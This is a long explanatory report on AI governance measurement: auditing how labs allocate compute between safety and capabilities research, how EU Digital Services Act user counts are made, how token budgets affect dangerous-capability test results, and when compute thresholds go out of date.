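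The proposal is to publish a breakdown like this perhaps every two weeks. Each report would describe the method, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

That sample would be quite good at catching large-scale mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute labelled as non-capabilities went to capabilities work, the chance that 30 independent draws would all miss it is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. If the mislabelled part were 2%, they would miss it about 55% of the time. This assumes that a reader would recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which the company would presumably write.

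A full breakdown of a company's compute is more useful than the safety share alone because it shows where any extra safety compute came from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a lab that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking the extra compute from customers doesn't change when the lab reaches each level of capability. Taking it from capabilities research delays each level, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but leaves customers with worse models later than they would otherwise have had.

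Whether a lab should take compute for safety only from customers, or from capabilities research too, depends mainly on how much customers would gain from the lab finishing its push to the frontier. If that gain is above a threshold, the lab should take compute only from customers. In a version of the model where going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking compute from customers early on lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did less than one percentage point better. These results depend on assumed inputs, so they are weak evidence about the actual risk. The two ways of finding the compute still have different effects, and a company that announced only that its safety share had risen from 4% to 11% would not reveal which one it chose.

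### What an auditor would have to establish

According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), also from the AI Futures Project, an auditor must confirm that the compute they can see is used as the company claims, and that the company has no more compute elsewhere.

For visible compute, an auditor can read logs, code and transcripts, and interview staff. For hidden compute, the auditor needs an inventory of the company's chips drawn from sources other than its job log, such as purchase records, leases and power bills. Satellite estimates would help only with large omissions, since leaving out a fifth of a site would often fall within their margin of error.

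Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is good enough to verify a slowdown, because it has loopholes and a binding cap would put companies under strong pressure to find ways around it. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. They reached this estimate by reasoning about a proposed system, not by measuring the error in a trial audit.

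It also matters whether the 6% error is a share of total compute or of the reported figure. If a company reports 15%, an error of six points of total compute would mean that its true share could be 21%, while an error of 6% of the reported figure would put it at 15.9%. The cap suggested in the version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog is 15%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate there that adopting the proposal in January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration in AI progress by a year, though they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

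Dean and Larsen worry most about two evasions that don't require an outright lie. A company can do capabilities work on compute that isn't in its accounts, or it can class that work as something else. People under pressure to meet a target tend to settle borderline cases in their own favour, and many small decisions of this kind could add up to a large error. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state that the company is doing neither, so that someone at the company would have to sign a false statement to hide it.

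For the same reason, they want companies to publish the figures in documents that carry penalties for misreporting. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires from large developers, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect executives who are liable for the number to check it carefully themselves. They accept that this wouldn't stop executives determined to deceive, or a group of staff who hid work from the leadership.

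### California's proposed cap

On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for new AI safety laws, written by its Government Operations Agency with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists among them the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, but doesn't give a number for the cap.

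Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. State-licensed evaluators would have full access to the companies, and the state would see the evaluators' unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the reporting duty as covering the amount of compute that companies use to automate AI development. To apply a cap on the share, the state would also need each company's total compute.

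The share of compute used for AI-run research is much harder to define than the share used for capabilities research as a whole, because AI agents are involved in work at several stages. Suppose a company uses 300 million H100-equivalent hours in a quarter, which is about 137,000 chips running nonstop. Running the agents that do research takes 9 million hours. The experiments those agents launch take another 90 million. Training runs that people launch, but for which agents wrote most of the code, take another 60 million. The share is then 3%, 33% or 53%, depending on whether the law counts only the first use, the first two or all three.

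A cap on the 3% would do very little, since an agent can start a huge experiment using only a few minutes of its own compute. The logs in the Dean and Larsen proposal would record which agent started each job, which is the information California needs here. The proposal's cap avoids the problem because it covers all capabilities research, whether a person or an agent launched it.

The reporting period matters too. A company that kept the share at 10% for eleven weeks and then raised it to 50% for two would report 16% for the quarter. With fortnightly reports, the increase would show up.

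None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and a bill it passes next year would by default take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers could make it take effect immediately with a two-thirds majority. The governor could also call a special session, and a law passed there would take effect about three months after the session. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the report and named several of its recommendations, but not the cap. Wiblin says the law must define AI research so that companies can't evade it by relabeling their work, and he expects them to challenge parts of the package in court.

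### Objections

The most common objection is that nobody can draw a clean line between safety research and capabilities research. The AI Futures Project largely agrees in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026. It says a regulator would find this line very difficult to draw, because companies know more about their research than regulators do and most research is probably a mixture of both.

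The group proposed replacing the distinction with a publication rule. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results. A company could still use this compute for capabilities work, but it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the benefit. The minimum might start at 5%, low enough that it wouldn't matter much if all of it went to capabilities, and rise towards 25% if the arrangement worked.

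The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company that must publish everything may avoid testing its safety ideas on its best code and algorithms, which would make the research less relevant to the models that matter. The group suggests exceptions for things like a model's architecture, and would let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, keep the distinction between capabilities work and other work but define capabilities broadly. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify work accurately, and prefer to count harmless work as capabilities rather than miss work that speeds up progress. They point out that the simplest robust rule would be to count everything an AI company does. They want exceptions for narrow kinds of safety and product work so that companies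 can still use compute for safety and give outsiders access to their models, but they would remove those exceptions if they proved too hard to police.

This is a reasonable approach for a cap, where the worry is that companies report too little. It works badly for a pledge like OpenAI's, because a strict definition would leave out much of the mixed research that a company sincerely counts as safety. A company could miss a 20% safety target under that definition and meet it under a broader one.

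Publishing a breakdown every two weeks could also show competitors when a company was starting a big training run or was short of chips for its customers. Lifland treats publication as desirable but not essential, since an auditor can verify the figures privately. That would protect the company, but competitors and the public would not see that it was holding back, which is part of what the group wants from disclosure.

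Some groups also doubt that a share of compute is the right thing to limit. The Institute for Progress, writing before the November proposals, wants limits to apply only to specific automated research that crosses a risk threshold, and warns that a broader slowdown could prevent a lot of useful innovation. It also wants any policy to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage, which is a real danger if only some companies accept a cap. The AI Futures Project has reservations about fixed shares because they gain most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when that time is worth less. But it also sees an advantage in fixed shares, which apply to every company equally, so a government can't easily use them to punish one it dislikes.

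A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August post disputed its claim that the US government could already require pacing. The reader wrote that no statute mentions compute allocation, and that passing one would take longer than the timelines the group is worried about. California's plan would fill that gap for companies that do business in the state, if it becomes law in time. Until then, a company can choose which compute total its stated share is measured against, as OpenAI did in 2023.

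## How are users counted when the number triggers legal duties?

In the EU, an online platform or search engine takes on extra legal duties when it averages at least 45 million monthly users there, roughly a tenth of the population. Each provider counts its own users, and the European Commission has set no official method. ChatGPT is so far above the threshold that the choice of method doesn't affect its status, but for a smaller service it can determine whether the duties apply.

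A service above the threshold in the Digital Services Act (DSA) must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, and submit to independent audits. Breaches can cost up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to Outlook India's *EU Says WhatsApp To Face Stricter Content Rules*.

Unlike the AI Act's compute rule, the DSA requires providers to publish their user count whether or not it reaches the threshold. They must do this at least every six months, using an average over the previous six. They have to send the count to the Commission only if asked. The Commission can also request the method behind the count, and it can designate a service on the basis of "any other information available", provided it hears the company first.

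### Who counts as a user

The legal term is "average monthly active recipients". A platform's count includes anyone who sees content on it and anyone who asks it to host content, such as a seller or an advertiser. A search engine's count includes only people who submit a query and see the results.

The European Commission's non-binding *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) tells providers to include people who never log in or buy anything, and to avoid, where possible, counting a person twice for using several devices. The two instructions are hard to follow together. A company can match a phone and a laptop if the user logs in on both, but otherwise it would have to track people across devices, which the guide says the duty to count does not authorize.

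Suppose a website records 60 million different devices a month and few of its visitors log in. If the average visitor uses 1.25 devices, the site has 48 million users and is over the threshold, but if the average is 1.5, it has 40 million and is under. The company can only estimate this average, perhaps from the visitors who log in, and they may behave differently from the rest.

Providers that can identify bots may leave them out, but they don't have to. The guide is also unclear about the period. It calls for a monthly average but describes the figure as covering everyone who used the service at least once in six months. If 60 million people each visited once, spread evenly over the six months, the monthly average would be 10 million and the six-month total 60 million. The monthly average is the better reading because the law requires it.

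### Zalando and the users it could not separate

Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells its own stock alongside products from outside sellers. Only the outside sellers' listings make it an online platform under the DSA, because a shop selling its own goods isn't hosting anyone else's content. The Commission designated Zalando in April 2023 based on more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, a figure it calculated from the value of the outside sellers' sales.

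The EU's General Court ruled for the Commission against Zalando on 3 September 2025. According to the court's press release, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), Zalando could not tell which of its 83 million users had seen outside sellers' listings, so the Commission could assume that all of them had. When Zalando and an outside seller offered the same product, they shared one product page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size.

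Sales are a poor measure of how many people have seen outside sellers' listings. Zalando's 30 million is about 36% of 83 million. If outside sellers had 36% of product pages and a shopper opened ten pages at random, the chance of seeing none of theirs would be about 1%. Real shoppers don't browse at random, but a method based on sales would still leave out most people who looked at a listing without buying.

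The judgment also prevents other companies from excluding people because they haven't registered, have refused cookies or use the app instead of the website, according to Garot's *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)*. Companies can exclude accidental visits, and the court noted that a reasonable minimum visit might be anywhere from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. The judges accepted that such a broad definition may lead some companies to overestimate. They saw no problem with that for a threshold, but held that underestimates would defeat the law's purpose. Zalando has appealed.

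### Three counts of Stripchat's users

Two user counts based on the same data can differ widely, as the adult site Stripchat shows. Its owner, Technius, reported 31.8 million monthly users in early 2023, using data from the web-analytics firm Similarweb. Technius had removed duplicate devices and then cut the total by 49% to exclude people who open one page and leave, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026).

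The Commission objected that Similarweb's count of unique visitors already filtered out many bounces, so Technius was removing them twice. Without the second deduction, the figure was just over 62 million. According to Adnkronos' *Stripchat è piattaforma molto grande*, the Commission designated the site on 20 December 2023.

ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026) reports that Similarweb later changed its method and put the figure for the same period at 37.3 million, which is below the threshold and much closer to the company's number than to the Commission's. The General Court still upheld the designation on 14 October 2026, because the Commission had to decide on the information it had at the time. The designation had already ended in May 2025, after about 17 months.

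The ruling decided whether the Commission acted lawfully, not how many people used Stripchat. When regulators replace a company's figure with a commercial estimate, the estimate can be less accurate than the company's figure. Technius's deduction was still poor, and it erred in the direction that would have kept the company outside the rules.

### Why there is no official method

The Commission charges very large services an annual fee in proportion to their users. For 2023, it used data from the analytics firms Similarweb and Sensor Tower instead of the companies' own figures. According to the General Court's judgment in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), officials explained that providers used different methods and data sources and that some claimed confidentiality.

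The court accepted the outside data, but it annulled the fee decisions for TikTok and Meta because the Commission had put its method in an annex to each decision. The Commission should have adopted the method in a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation to which the European Parliament or the member states can object. The judges also held that the count must mean the same thing for fees as for designation. They left the fees in place temporarily and gave the Commission a year to adopt a proper method.

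The Commission appealed. Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February, in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*, that the Commission had made the calculation method a lower priority. Legal 500 noted in November that the Commission still had not adopted a method for designations.

A common counting method would matter more for fees than for most designations. Doubling the count of a service that already has 100 million users does not change its status, but it can raise its share of the fees, which totalled €54.8 million across all services in 2025, according to the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Companies therefore have a reason to keep their counts low even when they are well above the threshold.

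### ChatGPT search

OpenAI publishes a user count only for ChatGPT's web search feature. The company reported 11.2 million monthly users in the EU as of October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. The figure for the six months to September 2025 was 120.4 million, the first above the threshold.

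A six-month average lags behind the current number of users when a service is growing fast. If monthly users grow by 10 million a month, from 20 million to 70 million, the average reaches 45 million only when the service has 70 million. ChatGPT search probably passed 45 million in a single month by the spring of 2025, but the published figure didn't show it until October.

The Commission then took more than ten months to act. In April 2026 it was still assessing whether ChatGPT fell under the strictest rules, and a spokesman said officials had to consider language models "case-by-case", according to *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (Williams and Meijer). Later that month OpenAI raised its user count to about 159 million, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026).

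On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, relying on the user count OpenAI had declared. Officials called it a "hybrid service" because it can answer from its training as well as by searching the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. The designation seems to have been delayed by the question of what kind of service ChatGPT is, since nobody disputed that it had enough users.

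The published count leaves out people who use ChatGPT without searching. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) calls the search users "only a slice". The designation likewise covers only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not the conversational part, according to Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. The Commission took the same approach to WhatsApp in January 2026, designating it based on the 51.7 million users of its public Channels feature and leaving private chats largely outside the rules.

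Counting only search users gives OpenAI some influence over the total. If ChatGPT searched the web for more or fewer of the questions people ask, the count would rise or fall even if the number of people using ChatGPT stayed the same. OpenAI must also be able to tell search users from other users. Since the Zalando judgment, a company that can't make such a distinction risks having all its users counted.

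The latest figure, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million users for the six months to 30 September 2026, or about 41% of the EU's population. OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the number or how it treats people who use several devices. This hardly affects whether it meets the threshold, since it would have to be counting each person more than four times on average for the true figure to be below 45 million. A service that reported 46 million, however, would fall below the threshold if 3% of those were duplicates.

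As of December 2026, ChatGPT's extra duties have not started, because the Commission gave the newly designated services until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). A service can lose its status if it stays below 45 million users for a year, which looks unlikely for ChatGPT if it keeps growing at its current rate.

### Weekly users in company announcements

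AI companies usually advertise weekly users worldwide. In October 2025, Sam Altman said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. OpenAI published its EU count of 120.4 million the same month. Altman's figure covers all uses of ChatGPT worldwide, while the EU figure covers one feature in 27 countries, so neither can be calculated from the other.

The number of users also depends on the period counted. Suppose 100 people use a service every day and another 100 use it once a month. The monthly count is 200, but the count for a typical week is about 123, because only about 23 of the occasional users use the service that week. A weekly count therefore understates the number of monthly users, by an amount that depends on how many are occasional users.

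A company can also choose its own definition of a user for an announcement, for example by counting accounts instead of people. OpenAI says its EU figure under the DSA "should not be relied upon or used for other purposes". Regulators should be at least as careful about using a weekly total to judge whether a service has crossed a legal threshold.

### User numbers in the AI Act

The AI Act also uses user numbers, but for models instead of services. They are among the criteria in Annex XIII for designating a model below the compute threshold as one with systemic risk. As adopted in 2024, the annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion with no threshold. The Commission still has to decide whether a model that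 reaches 10,000 business users has systemic risk.

Registered users are easier to count than visitors, because each one has an account. But it's unclear whether a firm with 500 employee accounts is one business user or 500. The wording "made available to" suggests that a customer counts even if it never uses the model.

The AI Act doesn't make providers publish either number, so the Commission would have to ask for them. The developer may not hold all the records, because many businesses use a model through a cloud company that has its own customer accounts. Suppose 7,000 firms are registered with the developer and 6,000 with a cloud company that resells the model. If 2,500 firms are on both lists, the model has 10,500 business users and the presumption applies, but if 3,500 are on both, it has 9,500 and the presumption doesn't apply. Neither company can work out the total without the other's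 customer list. If anyone can download a model's weights, businesses may run it without registering with anyone, and a count of registered users would miss them.

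## How much does a safety test's result depend on its compute budget?

A test's result can depend heavily on its compute budget, the most computation a model may spend on each task. Models can solve some hacking tasks with 50 million tokens that they fail with 2.5 million, but extra tokens make almost no difference on some medical questions. The tester chooses the budget, and in company safety tests the tester is often the developer.

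### The number behind "cannot"

Company safety frameworks mostly describe dangerous abilities in words. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of the model's tests and safeguards, puts a model at the "High" level for biology if it can give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known severe threat. Testers check for this by giving the model tasks, and they have to stop each attempt at some point. "The model cannot do this" therefore means that it didn't do it within a certain number of tokens, attempts and hours. Those limits are reference figures, just as a FLOP total is, but thresholds rarely include them.

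The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of its research on test budgets, reports that no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. On its shorter hacking tasks, AISI had been stopping models at 2.5 million tokens. A tester who applied that cap to The Last Ones would have correctly reported that no model finished it.

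Testers also count tokens in different ways. A model that uses tools rereads its earlier steps every time it takes a new one. If it takes 100 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each, it writes 100,000 tokens but reads about 5 million, so one tester could report 100,000 tokens and another about 5 million for the same run. AISI's researchers count everything the model reads and writes, while OpenAI plots some of its hacking results against output tokens only, so these budgets can't be compared directly.

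### What AISI's researchers found

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models at budgets well above the usual ones. The models were three successive versions each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the software had saved the answer. If a model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row, a second model ended the attempt.

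The table gives the average gain between the budget that published tests usually allow and the new cap. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the highest one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New cap (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
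| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath result is the least reliable because it comes from only 12 problems, so one extra solution adds about 8 percentage points. The gains also varied a lot between models.

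McFadyen and colleagues added AISI's earlier results from 71 hacking tasks, which ten models had attempted with up to 50 million tokens. To judge whether a score had levelled off, they looked at the last doubling of the budget:

gain per tenfold increase = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀(2)

A model that scored 60% with 25 million tokens and 61% with 50 million would be gaining about 3.3 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A gain of less than one point per tenfold increase counted as a plateau. On the hacking tasks, all ten models were still gaining more than that at 50 million tokens, so even this budget was too small to find their limits.

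AISI's summary adds that models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks, or roughly six, only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. It also reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, naming TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but doesn't specify whether this is in percentage points. The table shows gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points, but the starting points differ. For TerminalBench, McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from 7.3 million tokens, the top of the published range, while AISI measured it from about the bottom. Someone who read only one of these figures could conclude that budgets barely matter for software tests or that they matter a great deal.

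The number of attempts also affects the result. When McFadyen and colleagues split the 5 million tokens for Humanity's Last Exam among ten attempts, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the same change added only 3 points. Counting the best of ten attempts suits a hacking test, since an attacker can try each exploit and keep the one that works, but is less suitable for medical advice, because a patient with ten different answers doesn't know which is right.

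### Why a fixed budget understates newer models more

Tasks that take people longer also take AI models more tokens. AISI compared human working time with token use across 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Token use grew roughly as working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The variation around this trend is large.

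A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. This lowers an older model's score only slightly, because it would have failed most of those tasks anyway, but a newer model misses tasks it could have solved. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved a larger share of tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and the extra tasks tended to be harder. Newer models used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six. If progress had come mainly from efficiency, a fixed budget would have hidden much less of it.

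AISI measures this effect with an 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models on hacking tasks, the horizon is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the horizon's growth trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If that rate also held over the past year, the doubling time at 50 million tokens would be about 2.9 months.

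A token budget chosen for an older model can hide a large improvement in a newer one. Suppose a company tested its last model with 2.5 million tokens because extra tokens had stopped helping, and the model solved 40% of tasks at both that budget and 50 million. The new model solves 48% at the smaller budget and 70% at the larger one. If the company's rules require a full assessment after a 15-point rise, it can follow its own procedure at the old budget without triggering one, because the measured rise is only 8 points.

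Raising the budget for the new model alone causes the opposite error. By AISI's figures, the larger budget would lengthen the measured horizon sevenfold even if the model hadn't changed. The tester has to rerun the older model at the new budget, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range. Budgets matter in the same way for any safety argument that compares models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says at the start of its safety findings that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. That conclusion could change with the budget if one of the two makes better use of extra tokens.

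Time limits can have the same effect. The security company Endor Labs found that Fable 5 thought for longer and so ran out of time on more tasks than any model the company had tested before, which lowered its score. Newer models don't always benefit from a larger budget, though. AISI reports that they do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Budgets in company system cards

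OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, but not the Critical level for biology or the High level for AI self-improvement. The compute budget matters more for the two negative findings, because a failure may only mean that the test ended too soon, while a working exploit proves the ability however much compute it took.

The card describes the positive finding in the most detail. Experts had Astra try to break into a web browser and an operating-system kernel, with up to 64 subagents (helper agents it could direct) and almost no human guidance. Astra produced its first browser exploit after 29 hours, against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. If the experts had stopped after a day, they would have recorded no browser exploit. OpenAI set no time limit on ExploitGym, a benchmark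 of 869 known software flaws, but it capped the tokens at a number that the card's text doesn't give.

The card gives less detail about budgets for the negative findings. OpenAI describes the data and scoring of its four main tests for the Critical biology level, but gives no token or time limit for any of them. One self-improvement test, PostTrainBench Lite, gives Astra a single H100 chip and five hours, which OpenAI cut from ten, to improve a small language model. Researchers at an AI company would have far more chips and time. OpenAI acknowledges that its results are a lower bound and that "longer rollouts" (longer attempts) could reveal more.

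In a biology test, Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to complete a task with help from Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards for approved organisations. According to the November 2026 system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next biology threshold. A serious attacker would have more than 16 hours, and thezvi also objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have crossed the threshold.

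A paying user can afford much larger budgets than many tests allow. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

| Budget for one attempt | Cost at list price |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens (AISI's earlier cap) | $20 to $100 |
| 50 million tokens (the larger budget in AISI's study) | $400 to $2,000 |
| 1 billion tokens | $8,000 to $40,000 |

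Tool-using models read much more than they write, so the real cost is usually near the lower figure. One recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on a test that required rebuilding existing software from scratch, which would have taken a human engineer weeks. Fable's safeguards would block many dangerous requests regardless of how much the user spends, but tests of a model's underlying ability are meant to show what it could do if those safeguards failed.

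### Training thresholds don't count inference

A developer can also use inference compute to make up for less training. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to get frontier abilities from a model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and spending much more compute when the model answers. The last needs no extra training, so even a perfect record of training compute would not reveal it. Neither the EU AI Act nor the UK's non-statutory approach to frontier AI attaches a duty to inference compute. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 although its training took only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold.

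Ruiloba Portilla is less worried in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300. The post estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, more inference compute to match the score, although the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14. By either figure, the substitution takes much more inference compute, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Scores also levelled off at some point in every period the post examined, so a model with less training compute could not keep catching up by using more tokens.

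These findings conflict with AISI's less than they seem to. A score that rises five points with every tenfold increase in tokens has diminishing returns per token, but it is still rising. The benchmarks also differ. Ruiloba Portilla relied heavily on exam-style questions, while the steadiest gains in AISI's work came from hacking and command-line tasks, where a model can run its code and see whether it worked. Training thresholds therefore look more reliable for limiting what a model knows than for limiting what it can do as an agent with a large budget.

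### Testing at several budgets

Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set, and test for dangerous abilities up to that maximum. Signed technical specifications and logs would let an auditor check the declaration, which an outsider can't do from a published score. The proposal could be added to an annex to the EU's code of practice without any research breakthrough. McFadyen and colleagues propose that evaluators report the whole curve of scores against budgets, along with the number of attempts and the feedback the model received.

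The deployed maximum is hard to define. Caparelli Piochi would have developers declare it per call, meaning for each request to the model. But an agent can make hundreds of calls on one task. McFadyen and colleagues limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call but allowed up to 30 million tokens per attempt on their main benchmarks. A user can also start a new session where the last one ended, so the practical limit is often money. It would probably make more sense to base test budgets on who might misuse the model, with perhaps a few hundred dollars for an amateur and far more for a government. For models with downloadable weights, Caparelli Piochi asks only for disclosure in the model card, because the developer can't control how much compute other people use.

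Cost is the most obvious objection to larger token budgets. Running AISI's 71 hacking tasks five times each at 50 million tokens per attempt would take 17.75 billion tokens if every attempt used its full budget. At Fable 5.2's list price, that is at least $142,000 for one model, compared with about $7,100 at 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Successful attempts stop early, so the actual cost would be lower. A large developer could easily afford it, but an outside evaluator testing dozens of models might not.

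AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs, and to identify "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a larger budget no longer helps a model solve harder tasks. In earlier work, AISI found that the cost per success first falls as the budget rises, because tiny budgets produce almost no successes, then rises as the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Testing at the budget with the lowest cost per success saves money but can miss a model's ability to solve the hardest tasks, and an attacker who needs only one working exploit may be willing to pay more for it.

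The other objection is that extra compute adds little or nothing on some tasks. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and nearly doubling the largest usual budget for SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 points. Testers can check for this by reporting how failed attempts ended. In the runs where models learned whether their answers were right, about 39% of the failures on TerminalBench came from running out of tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. In nearly all the other failures, the model had started repeating itself. A larger budget could plausibly turn some of the failed TerminalBench attempts into successes, but few of those on SWE-Bench Pro.

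A plateau may also depend on how the model uses its tokens. HealthBench scores hardly rose when a single attempt had more tokens, but when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total among ten attempts, the share of conversations with at least one answer that passed their cut-off rose from 50% to 78%. They caution that different tools or a different way of dividing the compute might produce gains on the other benchmarks too.

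## When do thresholds and baselines go out of date, and who updates them?

A compute threshold goes out of date when developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, or when so many can afford to cross it that it no longer distinguishes the leading developers. Governments can update the threshold, but usually do so slowly, while companies can change the triggers in their own safety frameworks at any time.

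### Anthropic and David Sacks on where the frontier is

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish posted on X that most of the company's 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. He said these included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". He later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He gave no totals or method, so outsiders can't tell whether he counted synthetic data generation, for example.

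According to ITHome, McCandlish thinks that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and that a compute threshold of 10^26 operations can therefore miss capable models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is far too low. He attacked the figure on X in October, after a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked, and wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (partly quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he said the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold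 Could Raise Costs*. The article doesn't name any model that used 10^27 FLOP.

Both men could be right. McCandlish said "most", so Anthropic's largest models could still exceed 10^26, and Sacks may have had other companies in mind. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, but he says the company can't see their figures.

Data-centre capacity doesn't settle the question either, because a company with enough chips for a large run may not have used them on a single run. At 35% utilisation, a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 370,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has more than enough chips for that.

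One of the commenters on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov, had estimated the compute behind Anthropic's Opus 4 models, partly from the profit margins he thinks the company earns on them. After McCandlish's statement he revised his guesses. Multiplying them out with the formula for counting from a model's design gives:

Before: 6 × 650 billion active parameters × 78 trillion tokens ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

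After: 6 × 450 billion active parameters × 27 trillion tokens ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

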